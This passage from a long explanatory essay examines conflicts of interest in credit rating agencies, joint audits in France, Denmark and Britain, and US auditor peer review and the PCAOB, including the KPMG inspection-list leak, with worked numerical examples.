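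The rule prevents large owners from controlling two agencies, but it does not cap a stake in a single agency. An investor can therefore hold, for example, 20% of one agency and 4.9% of another. As in the earlier example, that investor would lose money if the first agency exposed the second.

Evidence that owners influence ratings comes from a different conflict, in which an investor holds stakes in both an agency and its clients. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Moody's rated bonds from companies in which these investors had important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater when the stake was larger or had been held longer, and Moody's ratings were not more informative. This does not show that either investor asked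 for favourable ratings, since analysts could have known who owned Moody's and favoured these companies without being asked.

A limit on stakes in rival agencies would not have prevented this. Another European rule addresses the problem more directly by barring an agency from rating a company if the same investor holds at least 10% of both. Smaller joint holdings, starting at 5%, must be disclosed.

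### Two ratings for structured products

The 2013 rules also require issuers of structured products to obtain ratings from at least two agencies. This is close to the compulsory purchase that works in Bolton and colleagues' model, but Europe has more than two agencies, so an issuer can approach three and publish the two most favourable ratings.

The rule should still reduce shopping if the agencies are honest. If three agencies are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a bad product has a 27% chance of getting at least one good rating, but less than a 3% chance of getting two. The rule offers little protection if the second agency copies the first. More than 84% of the AAA-rated CDO value that Moody's or S&P rated between 1997 and 2007 carried ratings from both, so most of those securities, by value, would have satisfied the rule.

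In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) tested whether the returns investors demanded on 12,469 tranches issued in Europe between 1998 and 2018 changed after regulatory reforms. Investors treated complete agreement among agencies, which the researchers took as a possible sign of catering, as a risk before the reforms but not afterwards. Signs of shopping remained, particularly for tranches with fewer published ratings.

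These results reflect investors' fears about catering, which could have eased without any change in how agencies behaved. Investors in AAA tranches also continued to rely heavily on ratings. Karimov and colleagues do not claim that the rules caused the change. Many tranches already had two ratings before 2013, and the crisis could have made both agencies and investors more careful.

### The small-agency rule and the market since 2013

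An issuer that plans to hire two or more credit rating agencies must consider one with no more than 10% of the EU market. The issuer can decide against the small agency but must document that decision, according to *CRA Market Share Calculation 2024* (2024) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). A note in the issuer's files is enough to comply. ESMA supervises the agencies and publishes their market shares, but national regulators enforce this rule.

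The three largest agencies have kept nearly all of the market. Keogh reported in the *Financial Mirror* that, by ESMA's first calculation, Moody's and S&P together earned more than 70% of 2012 revenue and Fitch almost 18%. Nineteen of the 22 registered groups had less than 10% each. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) found that the largest three had held a combined share of more than 90% for years, despite a decade of support for smaller rivals. Their share was still above 90% in 2022, according to PwC Legal. In reviews published in 2015 and 2016 respectively, ESMA and the European Commission had considered it too soon to judge much of the 2013 package.

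Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU, with similar results. According to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the British financial regulator, the three largest agencies held 92.1% of the market in 2021 and 91.6% in 2024. Fitch gained slightly and Moody's lost about two percentage points. DBRS, the largest of the small agencies, fell from 3.8% to 2.8%.

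A few small agencies have done better. CRIF (2026), an Italian group that owns two of them, said in its own press release in February 2026 that its EU market share had grown by almost 20%, while most other agencies' shares had fallen. This growth is relative to its previous share, so a 20% rise would take an agency with 1% of the market to 1.2%.

Judging by market shares, the rule has not created a strong fourth competitor, but market shares don't measure whether ratings would be more accurate if it had. Issuers have good reason to stay with agencies that investors already know. A small agency can try to win them over with better analysis, which may take years to gain recognition, or with a higher rating, which helps the issuer immediately. Griffin and colleagues cite evidence that DBRS gave more optimistic ratings before American regulators formally recognised it. A small agency paid by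 investors would have less reason to offer higher ratings, but the European rule brings small agencies business from issuers.

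## Two audit firms for one company: France, Denmark and British proposals

In a joint audit, two separate firms sign one report on the same accounts. This makes it harder for a company to drop an unwelcome opinion than an unwelcome credit rating. A company that must publish two ratings can approach three agencies and drop the strictest. France has required joint audits of its listed companies since 1966. Denmark had a similar rule until 2005, and Britain considered one for its largest companies from 2019 but never adopted it.

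### How the two firms divide the work

Both firms begin by studying the whole company, according to H3C's *Joint audit in France* (2022), a guide from the French audit regulator. They judge where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and agree on how large an error has to be to matter. They then divide the detailed checks, for example by subsidiary or by type of account, and swap some parts over the years. When each firm has finished its share, it reviews the other's files to decide whether the evidence supports the conclusions, a step called cross-review. Both firms then sign a joint opinion, and if they disagree, the report has to give both views.

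The engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings, but a joint auditor mostly sees the other firm's record of its work, so cross-review is a weaker check. Suppose an auditor misses a certain fraud 20% of the time. If a second auditor independently repeated the work, both would miss the fraud 4% of the time. If the second auditor only reads the file and notices a quarter of the misses, the fraud goes undetected 15% of the time. Someone reading a file can spot a skipped step or a weak explanation, but is less likely to spot a good forgery.

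Cross-review can work well when the auditors disagree about a matter of judgement. In 2002 Salustro, a second-tier French firm that audited Vivendi Universal alongside Arthur Andersen, rejected an accounting treatment that Andersen had allowed. The stock market regulator eventually supported Salustro. H3C lists Vivendi and the perfume retailer Marionnaud among several cases in which having two auditors helped uncover problems.

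A joint auditor gets no reward for exposing its colleague, unlike the auditors in Kofman and Lawarrée's game. If it refuses to sign, it may lose the client and the goodwill of a firm with which it shares other clients. Its main reason to speak up is liability. In France, if both firms committed the fault, an injured investor can claim full compensation from either one, which can then recover the other's share. The threat of liability works only if the firms think exposure is likely enough.

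A client that wants a lenient audit now has to find two lenient firms instead of one, but it still chooses both. French companies appoint auditors for six years at a time, which makes it harder to punish a strict one. For this reason, H3C considers long appointments good for independence.

### When each firm leaves the work to the other

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, argue that a joint audit by one big and one small firm may be worse than an audit by a single firm. The evidence one firm collects also protects the other, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. Together they can then collect less precise evidence than one firm would alone.

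The following example illustrates the problem, though it is not their model. A minimal audit has a 40% chance of missing a serious error. Each further block of work costs 15 and halves that chance. A missed error costs the auditors 400 in total, which joint auditors split 70:30. The table shows how much each block reduces an auditor's expected loss.

| Block of work | Chance of a miss afterwards | Worth to a sole auditor | Worth to the 70% firm | Worth to the 30% firm |
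|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Second | 10% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Third | 5% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

A sole auditor does three blocks, because the third is worth 20 and costs 15. The larger joint auditor stops after two. The smaller one would do the first block if nobody else did, but it does none because it can rely on the larger one. The chance of missing the error doubles from 5% to 10%.

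Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered this objection in its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019). It replied that a fairly equal division of work would also divide the risk fairly equally, and that joint and several liability would give each firm a strong reason to review the other's work. (Under this kind of liability, a claimant can demand the whole loss from either firm if both were at fault.)

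In the example, splitting liability equally would not be enough. Each block of work would be worth half as much to each firm as to a sole auditor, so the third would be worth 10 and neither firm would do it. Joint and several liability works better. If the smaller firm can pay only 40, the larger firm must pay the other 360, so the third block is worth 18 to the larger firm. It then does all the work a sole auditor would have done. The audit is as good as a sole auditor's, but the smaller firm adds nothing to it.

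The example assumes each firm can do as little as it likes, but a regulator can require a minimum share of the work and inspect the files to see whether the cross-review took place. The risk to their reputations also discourages firms from doing too little, since a scandal can hurt each one as badly as if it had been the only auditor.

The CMA reported that most British audit firms wanted to limit each firm's liability to its own share of the work or the blame. PwC could not imagine doing a joint audit without a cap on liability. KPMG pointed out that a firm with a smaller share of the liability would have less reason to do a good audit.

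### Denmark's "lunch auditors"

Danish law made both auditors liable but left the company to decide how they shared the work. H3C cites a survey in which one firm received more than 80% of the fees in over half of the audits. In those audits, the other firm examined so little of the accounts that it had little basis for questioning them.

H3C's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* summarises a comparison of the two systems by researchers in Copenhagen and Dijon. In 1995 a Danish guidance note recommended that both auditors take part in every phase of the audit, but it set no minimum share. Danes began to speak of the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed the report, though such extreme cases were apparently not widespread. After a scandal at a listed company, parliament voted in 2001 to make the second auditor optional, and the requirement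 ended in 2005. The share of listed companies using a single auditor was 68% that year and 98% by 2019.

Evidently, very few Danish companies thought the second auditor was worth the money. That does not settle whether investors benefited from having two auditors, because managers might prefer to face only one.

French regulators intervened when they saw the same imbalance. In 1993 they barred companies from choosing two auditors who belonged to the same firm. A 2007 professional standard requires the two firms to divide the work in a balanced way, review each other's work and document that review in their own files. Since 2012 H3C has presumed that a division is balanced if neither firm has more than 60% of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70%. Its inspectors check the files for the imbalance that ruined the Danish system. H3C says the vast majority of joint audits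 are now balanced and effective, though it is judging a system that it runs.

### Quality and fees

Researchers often measure audit quality by abnormal accruals. Suppose a company reports a profit of 100 but has received only 70 in cash. The other 30 are accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. If similar companies would have accruals of 20, the remaining 10 are abnormal and may mean managers have inflated the profit.

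Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, compared French companies by how many of their two auditors belonged to the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Companies with one Big Four auditor had smaller abnormal accruals that raised profits than companies with none, and those with two had smaller ones still. Every company in the comparison had a joint audit, so the result cannot show whether two auditors are better than one. It fits Deng and colleagues' worry about unequal pairs, but it also fits DeAngelo's simpler argument that large auditors are stricter. Francis and colleagues also found that Big Four auditors were more common at companies with more dispersed ownership, where outside shareholders may have demanded better accounts as well as bigger auditors.

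In Sweden, some companies voluntarily hire a second audit firm. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues (2012), in *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?*, studied listed and private companies there separately. Companies with joint audits reported their earnings more conservatively, and had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings. But companies that choose to pay for a second auditor may already be unusually careful, or may want to show lenders that they are, and a law requiring joint audits would not make reluctant companies careful.

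Denmark's change of law allows a better comparison because the same companies had joint audits one year and could drop them the next. Among non-financial listed companies between 2002 and 2010, those with joint audits paid higher fees than those with a single auditor, but their abnormal accruals did not differ significantly. The fee difference shrank over time, and part of the initial saving may have been a discount that the remaining auditor offered to win the whole engagement.

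The Danish comparison has weaknesses too. European companies were adopting new international accounting standards at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Denmark also has few listed companies, and many of their joint audits before 2005 were badly unbalanced. The lack of a difference in quality is therefore weaker evidence about joint audits on the French model than about the Danish version. Holm and Thinggaard (2018), in *From joint to single audits*, drew a finer comparison between audits by a single big firm, joint audits with one big firm and joint audits with two. Self-selection is still a problem, because companies that kept two auditors after 2005 chose to do so.

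Abnormal accruals are also a crude measure. If a company invents both a sale and the cash from it, as Wirecard did on a large scale, its accruals can look normal. A fast-growing company can also have unusual accruals even though its accounts are honest. Danish researchers could not use clearer signs of a failed audit, such as corrections to past accounts, because there were too few cases.

The evidence for higher fees is stronger. *Joint Audit*, by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), compares 110 large French companies with Britain's FTSE 100 in 2017. Audits cost 10% to 28% more in France for all but the largest companies. The two countries differ in many other ways that could affect fees, but H3C quotes a similar range of 10% to 30% for the extra cost of a joint audit. Biswas, Lont and colleagues, in *Mandated joint audits*, also found higher fees in France, together with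 lower audit risk, so the higher fees may pay for some reduction in risk.

In *Joint Audit*, Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues (2013) reviewed the research and found only limited support for the claim that joint audits improve quality. H3C relies partly on the observation that no major French listed company has gone bankrupt because of fraud. Such bankruptcies are rare everywhere, so their absence from one country is weak evidence about its auditors.

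### What Britain considered

In 2019 the Big Four audited 97% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock exchange. The Competition and Markets Authority worried that companies had too little choice, and that the collapse of one of the four firms would leave only three. It recommended joint audits in which at least one firm came from outside the Big Four and each firm received at least 30% of the fee. The requirement would apply when a company next put its audit out to tender, so the change would take up to ten years.

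The CMA proposed to exempt the very largest companies, because smaller "challenger" firms were not yet able to audit them, even jointly. If such a company had hired two Big Four firms instead, it would have had little choice when replacing them. Britain requires companies to change auditors periodically, and a company that had to replace both would have had only the other two to choose from. The CMA suggested that for these companies the regulator should sometimes appoint a separate firm to review the audit as it happened and report only to the regulator.

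For everyone else, the plan would have encouraged the mixed pairs that Deng and colleagues warn about. The CMA relied heavily on what it heard from France, where finance directors and the chairs of audit committees (the board members who oversee the auditors) almost unanimously rejected the usual criticisms. Their practical experience deserves weight, although most of them had presumably never seen the same company audited by a single firm.

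The government and the CMA considered two alternatives, which would have given challengers more work but much less opportunity to monitor the Big Four.

| | Joint audit | Shared audit | Market-share cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's work | Part of the audit, with at least 30% of the fee | Part of the audit, for example some subsidiaries | The whole audit of some companies |
| Who signs the report | Both firms | The main auditor | The only auditor |
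| Can the challenger review the larger firm's work? | Yes | No | No |

In a shared audit, the challenger passes its results to the main auditor, which takes sole responsibility for the report. The CMA objected that this would strengthen the impression that challengers were less capable and would keep them from the difficult parts of the audit.

The CMA also feared that a cap would encourage the Big Four to drop their riskiest and least profitable clients, which inexperienced firms would then have to audit alone. A cap could also weaken competition by reserving some companies for challengers and leaving the rest to the Big Four. The benefits are uncertain because the evidence that concentration lowers audit quality is mixed, according to Bleibtreu and Stefani's *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*.

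The government nevertheless preferred shared audits. Its 2021 proposals, in *Business Secretary launches major overhaul of UK's audit regime*, would have made large companies give a challenger "a meaningful portion" of the work, and suggested a possible cap. According to PKF's *Audit and corporate governance reforms*, the portion was to be at least 10%, and preferably nearer 30%, measured by, for example, fees or revenue. The CMA urged the government to be ambitious about shared audits. ICAS's *Reviewing the UK Government's feedback* explains that, after consultation, ministers decided to let a new regulator set the percentage and to keep the cap in reserve.

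Parliament never passed the necessary law. The previous government shelved the reform in November 2023 and Labour revived it, according to City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms*. On 20 January 2026 ministers abandoned the bill, citing the cost to large companies and the improvement in audits since 2018, as ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026) reported. By then the bill contained little about competition, and shared audit had "long since faded from discussion", as Hinks noted in *Government reneges on audit reform*.

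Challengers' share of FTSE 350 audits nevertheless rose from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, according to the *Audit market and competition developments* update (2025) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator. They earned only 2% of the fees, however, so their average client in the index paid roughly a seventh as much as the average Big Four client. A cap on the number of audits would thus have very different effects from a cap on fees. All 29 companies in the index that changed auditors in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

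The FRC has no specific powers over competition, so it tries to help smaller firms improve. Those that commit to better quality systems may face fewer formal inspections in 2026 and 2027. That could free time and money for the improvements, but the FRC still sees a gap in quality between the largest firms and the rest. Fewer inspections also make problems less likely to be detected, and smaller firms often have fewer clients to lose if they are.

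### When one client pays more than 15% of the fees

European law deals with fee dependence separately. Under the EU's 2014 audit regulation, the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must tell the client's audit committee if the client has provided more than 15% of the auditor's total fees in each of the last three years. The auditor and the committee discuss the threat to independence and possible safeguards, and the committee has to consider whether a second auditor should review the work before the audit report comes out. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years.

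The rule is milder than a cap. An auditor can take 40% of its income from one client for three years before the rule applies, and the client's audit committee then decides whether to bring in a reviewer. Committee members who want reliable accounts will probably agree to one, but a committee that is too close to the managers can consider the idea and reject it.

The 15% threshold makes it harder for a small audit firm to win its first large client, but hardly affects the biggest firms. Energy companies in the FTSE 350 paid an average fee of £13 million in 2024, so an auditor would need a total income of about £87 million for one such fee to make up 15% of it. The ten largest audits in the index cost about £425 million in total, and a firm with an income of £3 billion could take on all ten and remain below 15%.

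Joint audits make each auditor less dependent on any one client by splitting the fee. A client that would have provided 20% of a small firm's income provides about 10% if the firm does half the audit. Joint audits also give each auditor more clients to lose. If four equal firms share 60 clients, each has 15, and by DeAngelo's reasoning the chance of detection must exceed 6.7% to keep a firm honest. If two firms audit every client, each firm has 30 half-sized clients and the threshold falls to 3.3%.

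The 2014 regulation normally requires a company to change auditors after ten years, but a member state may allow up to 20 years if the company holds a tender, and up to 24 if it has joint auditors. This encourages joint audits but partly defeats their purpose, because a company can hire a second firm in order to keep the first one longer.

### Who may own an audit firm

EU law also requires auditors or other audit firms to hold a majority of the votes in an audit firm and of the seats on the board that runs it. Most American states have a similar rule for accounting firms. These rules are meant to give control to people who could lose their licences over a false report. But those people can hold a majority of the votes without receiving a majority of the profits, and outside investors can influence a firm by deciding how much to invest in it.

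Since 2021 private-equity funds, which usually buy businesses to sell them a few years later, have invested heavily in accounting. In the United States they typically split the firm in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the fund buys into a separate company that does the tax and consulting work and supplies the audit practice with staff and services. TowerBrook invested in EisnerAmper this way in 2021, and New Mountain Capital bought most of Grant Thornton's American non-audit business in 2024. Cinven agreed to buy a majority stake in Grant Thornton's British firm the same year.

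The FRC thinks private capital could help firms invest in quality, skills and technology. It says mid-sized firms struggle to compete with the Big Four partly because they lack access to investment, so private equity might produce the stronger challengers that British legislation did not.

A short-term owner, however, has less reason to worry about scandals that take years to emerge. If a bad audit has a 10% chance of coming to light each year, the chance that it does so is 41% within five years and 65% within ten. A fund that sells after five years leaves the later scandals to the buyer. The buyer would pay less if it knew about the bad audits, but they are hard to find from outside. The audit firm's partners may still be there when a scandal breaks, so the effect of short-term ownership depends heavily on how far they control the audits in practice.

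One fund can also back competing firms. New Mountain had invested in Citrin Cooperman, another American accounting firm, in 2021 and did not sell it to Blackstone until 2025. For several months it therefore had large interests in two rivals. It owned neither audit practice, but a scandal in one could have damaged the tax and consulting business that shared its name. By the earlier calculation, an investor with similar stakes in two auditors loses money when one exposes the other. Rules that give auditors most of the votes do not prevent this, because they do not limit how many firms one investor may back.

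Funds also own many other companies that need auditors. Independence rules generally stop a firm from auditing a company that its own investor controls. If six firms can audit a fund's companies and the fund invests in two of those firms, its companies have only four left to choose from.

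## American accounting firms that reviewed one another

From 1977 until the early 2000s, American accounting firms judged how well a rival ran its whole audit practice, whereas a French joint auditor reads the other firm's files on one shared client. This peer review programme covered nearly all auditors of listed companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave the job to a public inspector.

### How the programme worked

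In the mid-1970s, bribery scandals and corporate bankruptcies led Congress to consider regulating auditors. The profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, responded in 1977 by creating its own system in consultation with the SEC. In 1988 it required firms that audited listed companies to join. About 1,300 firms belonged by 2002, and they audited more than 99% of the American companies registered with the SEC, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

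Each firm underwent a review every three years. It could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use an association of accounting firms, or hire another firm of its choice. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that firms had hired another firm for 914 of 1,001 reviews. The AICPA banned reciprocal reviews, so a firm could not review its own reviewer. Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of this ban.

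Reviewers assessed a firm's quality controls, such as its training and rules on independence. They interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files, but did not repeat the audits. The AICPA barred them from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded some of the audits most likely to have been flawed.

The AICPA published the reviewers' opinion without naming the clients whose audits they had examined. An unmodified opinion was a pass, although it could list significant weaknesses, and one that listed none was called clean. Firms with serious weaknesses received a modified opinion, and the worst received an adverse one. In one adverse opinion, the reviewers reported that five of the six audits they had examined were substandard.

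A committee of accountants ran the programme. The Public Oversight Board, whose five members represented the public, supervised the committee. The SEC checked the Board's work and read some of the reviewers' papers. But the audit firms' membership dues funded the Board. In 2000 an expert panel recommended that the Board set its own budget and that reviewers treat it as their main client. The AICPA refused to make the Board the client, and the Board's new charter capped its budget at $5.2 million a year.

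The SEC's chief accountant at the time told GAO that one or more of the largest firms had been reluctant to pay for a review of their compliance with the independence rules. The Board said in 2001 that it had enough money for its work, but a supervisor that needs the firms' consent to spend more will find it hard to start an investigation they dislike.

### Why a reviewer might hold back

A harsh opinion could win the reviewer some of its rival's clients, but it could also provoke retaliation. The ban on reciprocal reviews prevented the most direct kind. A firm could still worry that one harsh opinion would end a general habit of leniency, and that its own reviewer would then be harsh too. If it did not pass its own review, it could not review others. The earlier calculation on repeated encounters showed that a small group of patient firms can sustain this kind of tacit agreement.

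A reviewer also has less to gain from severity when it has more rivals. Suppose a damning opinion costs the reviewed firm 100 in future profits, all of which go to its competitors, while making enemies costs the reviewer 40. If the two firms are the only auditors in a town, the reviewer gains 100 and comes out 60 ahead. If they are two of five equal national firms, the reviewer gains only 25 and ends up 15 worse off, while the other three firms share the remaining 75 without offending anyone.

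Hilary and Lennox found some evidence that rivalry makes reviewers harsher. Reviewers gave harsher opinions to their competitors, and the study counted two firms as competitors if they were within 50 miles of each other or were both national firms. With a limit of 150 miles, the difference was smaller but still significant. Nearby rivals may have known more about local firms, or may have exaggerated their faults. Exaggeration looks less likely, because Hilary and Lennox read every reviewed firm's reply and found none that disputed the reviewer's findings. If weak firms chose distant reviewers in the hope of leniency, those reviewers would have seen worse firms on average and should have given harsher opinions, unless they really were more lenient.

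The firm under review could also replace a strict reviewer. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, examined 907 cases in which they could compare a firm's current and previous reviewers. Of the 26 firms whose last opinion had been modified or adverse, 18 (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 32% of the others. This looks like the shopping that issuers of structured products did among rating agencies, but there is only weak evidence that it worked. They estimated that firms would have received worse opinions if they had made the opposite choice about switching, but the result was significant only at the 10% level.

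AICPA-appointed teams gave harsher reviews than associations of firms did. One would expect this if assigned reviewers have less reason to please, as in Gujarat, but the appointed teams did only 14 reviews.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The programme's best-known failure was Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Deloitte examined 240 of Andersen's audits for the year to 31 August 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte finished the review several months after 31 August, the date CNN (2002) gave for it.

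Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The next day, Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001) reported that Deloitte had just completed its review of Andersen and wanted to do more work because of the collapse. Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, supported extending the review to other offices, including the Houston office that had audited Enron. Enron had paid Andersen about $1 million a week for auditing and consulting the previous year, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001).

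Deloitte issued its report in December, and newspapers covered it on 3 January 2002. Deloitte gave an unmodified opinion, finding "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. However, Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte had found fault with the documentation of some procedures, with communications with clients' audit committees, and with the letters in which managers confirm what they have told the auditor. Three weeks after the newspaper coverage, a House subcommittee held a hearing on Andersen's destruction of Enron documents.

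The timing was terrible for the programme, but it does not prove that Deloitte went easy on a rival. If a firm carries out 2,000 audits, one of them disastrous, and a reviewer picks 240 at random, the reviewer will miss the disastrous one 88% of the time. If ten are disastrous, the reviewer will still miss them all 28% of the time. The AICPA's rule would also have kept Deloitte from testing the Enron audit once someone sued over it.

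The review was still misleading, because readers could easily take a pass as reassurance about the audits themselves. Of the 1,001 opinions that Hilary and Lennox collected, 960 were passes (unmodified opinions), and more than half of those listed at least one significant weakness.

Large firms did sometimes find serious faults in each other's work. PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG, and the SEC said that conflicts of interest should have invalidated five of the audits. According to CFO, the SEC reportedly wrote in a letter that the findings were the worst from any review of a large firm in 15 years. But CNN reported in January 2002 that, according to an SEC staff report, the large firms' reviews often contained major mistakes that the final assessment ignored. If so, some of the leniency came after the investigation, when the reviewer chose what to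 put in the published opinion.

### What clients learned from the reviews

Hilary and Lennox tested whether the reviewers' opinions mattered by counting how many listed clients each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. They used reviews from 1997 to 2003 and excluded both Andersen and cases in which the auditor had resigned.

| Opinion | Firms | Average change in number of clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
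|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13% | 6% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 14% | 14% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 5% | 29% |

Clients seem to have left the weaker firms because of the reviews rather than what they already knew about the firms. Firms that received a bad opinion had not lost an unusual number of clients in the year before. Clients also responded to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as a missing list of companies in which staff may not invest, but not to weaknesses visible in the accounts.

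Firms with clean opinions were also less likely to have had a client that the SEC accused of publishing materially misleading accounts. This outside measure of quality is not fully independent, though, because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate. Casterella and colleagues, cited by Lennox and Pittman, used data from a company that insures auditors against liability and found that firms with unfavourable opinions were more likely to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

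The 6.8% figure is less dramatic than it looks because Hilary and Lennox divided each firm's net change in clients by one plus its number of clients. A firm that lost its only client therefore counted as a fall of 50%. If six of the 41 firms had lost their only client and the others had not changed, the average fall would have been 7.3%.

The evidence comes mostly from small firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one listed client, and only seven were national firms. The results hold without those seven, so the study provides little evidence on whether Deloitte, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the other large firms reviewed each other honestly. Small firms were also numerous enough to avoid relying on the same few reviewers, whereas critics worried mainly about the largest firms.

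Critics could accept all of these findings and still distrust the programme. Harold Williams, a former SEC chairman, told the Senate in 2002 that peer review was "too incestuous", and the Public Oversight Board itself reported that people saw it as "clubby". Only 4% of opinions were modified or adverse. Clients' reactions suggest that the firms given those opinions were worse than the rest, but reviewers could still have been too lenient and passed an unknown number of bad firms.

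Reviewers who mostly check files and procedures will catch an auditor that forgets procedures more easily than one that accepts generous accounting, since the lenient auditor's files can be in perfect order. A client may also use peer reviews to avoid careless auditors and still prefer a lenient one.

### A public inspector

In January 2002 the SEC announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board. The Board then voted to close itself down and ceased to exist on 1 May. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, passed that July, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Peer review continued for the audits of private companies.

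The PCAOB removed the main conflicts of interest in peer review. It chooses its own inspectors, who may not work for an audit firm at the same time. Listed companies fund it through fees proportional to their market value, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. In its first years, fieldwork typically took five months at a large firm and four days at a small one.

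Critics feared that the PCAOB had given up expertise to gain independence, because peer reviewers were practising auditors with current knowledge. The loss was probably modest at first, because the early inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice. Their knowledge would become dated, however, if they stayed away from auditing for long.

Lennox and Pittman compared 545 PCAOB reports issued from 2005 to 2007 with 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007. Clients responded to peer reviews, though much less strongly from 2004, when reviewers stopped examining the audits of listed companies. They found no significant response to PCAOB reports and attribute this to the reports' format. Peer reviewers gave an overall opinion and published weaknesses in a firm's quality controls, and clients seem to have responded mainly to this information. The PCAOB gives no overall grade and,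 under Sarbanes–Oxley, must keep criticisms of quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

The PCAOB's list of faulty audits was also hard to interpret. Reports on firms with one listed client contained 0.5 weaknesses on average, while reports on firms with at least 100 contained 10.5. Large firms were not necessarily worse, because inspectors had examined more of their audits, and the reports on those firms did not disclose how many.

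This does not show that the inspections were worse than peer reviews. Firms with clean PCAOB reports were somewhat better at keeping and winning clients than firms with several weaknesses, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Lennox and Pittman also cite Gunny and Zhang, who found that when PCAOB inspectors reported violations of accounting rules, the audit firm's clients tended to have less reliable earnings figures. They found no such link for peer reviews. The inspectors may have been better at finding bad audits, while the peer reviewers wrote reports that clients could use more easily.

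The PCAOB found the old peer reviews useful. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had a previous peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share was 3% in 2005 and zero in 2006 and 2007, which suggests that inspectors went to the worst firms first. Inspectors also found more weaknesses at firms that peer reviewers had criticised, so the two groups agreed to some extent about which firms were weak, despite their different incentives.

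Keeping criticisms secret gives a firm a reason to fix its problems, but in the meantime it removes the threat of losing clients, on which DeAngelo's argument depends. The PCAOB can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies, so it relies less on clients to discipline firms than the peer reviewers did. Hilary and Lennox asked the PCAOB why Congress had chosen secrecy, and were told only that Congress had made the decision.

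### The leak to KPMG

A public inspector can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff, and he brought confidential documents with him, including that year's list. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed later lists to a former colleague who had moved to the firm.

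In 2016 KPMG staff rechecked the files of audits on the list before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had been warned of a coming inspection reported the warning. The firm then told the regulators and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for the leak and for its auditors' cheating on internal training exams.

The lists were valuable because inspectors can review only a sample of a firm's audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits and inspectors review 50. If the firm does not know which 50, it must do all 1,000 properly to be sure of a good result. With the list, it can fix those 50 files and neglect the rest, and the inspectors will conclude that the whole firm has improved.

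Wada wanted a job rather than a bribe. That temptation is difficult to remove because the PCAOB needs experienced auditors as inspectors, and the large firms they inspect want to hire the same people. A long ban on moving to an inspected firm would weaken the temptation, but it would also discourage good auditors from becoming inspectors. Choosing which audits to inspect at the last moment and telling few people would make a leak less useful without discouraging applicants.

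### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB is independent of audit firms but still exposed to political pressure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The PCAOB was still a separate body at the start of 2026, with a smaller budget, and it still inspects the auditors of listed companies. The largest audit firms could resist paying for the Public Oversight Board's investigations, but they have no such power over the PCAOB. The SEC, however, can replace the PCAOB's leaders and reduce its budget.

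## Ship classification societies: rivals required to inspect each other

When a shipowner moves a ship from one classification society to a rival, the rival receives the old society's records and must also inspect the ship, so it may find a corroded tank that the old society overlooked. In the American peer reviews, accounting firms read a rival's files but did not repeat its audits.

### What the societies do

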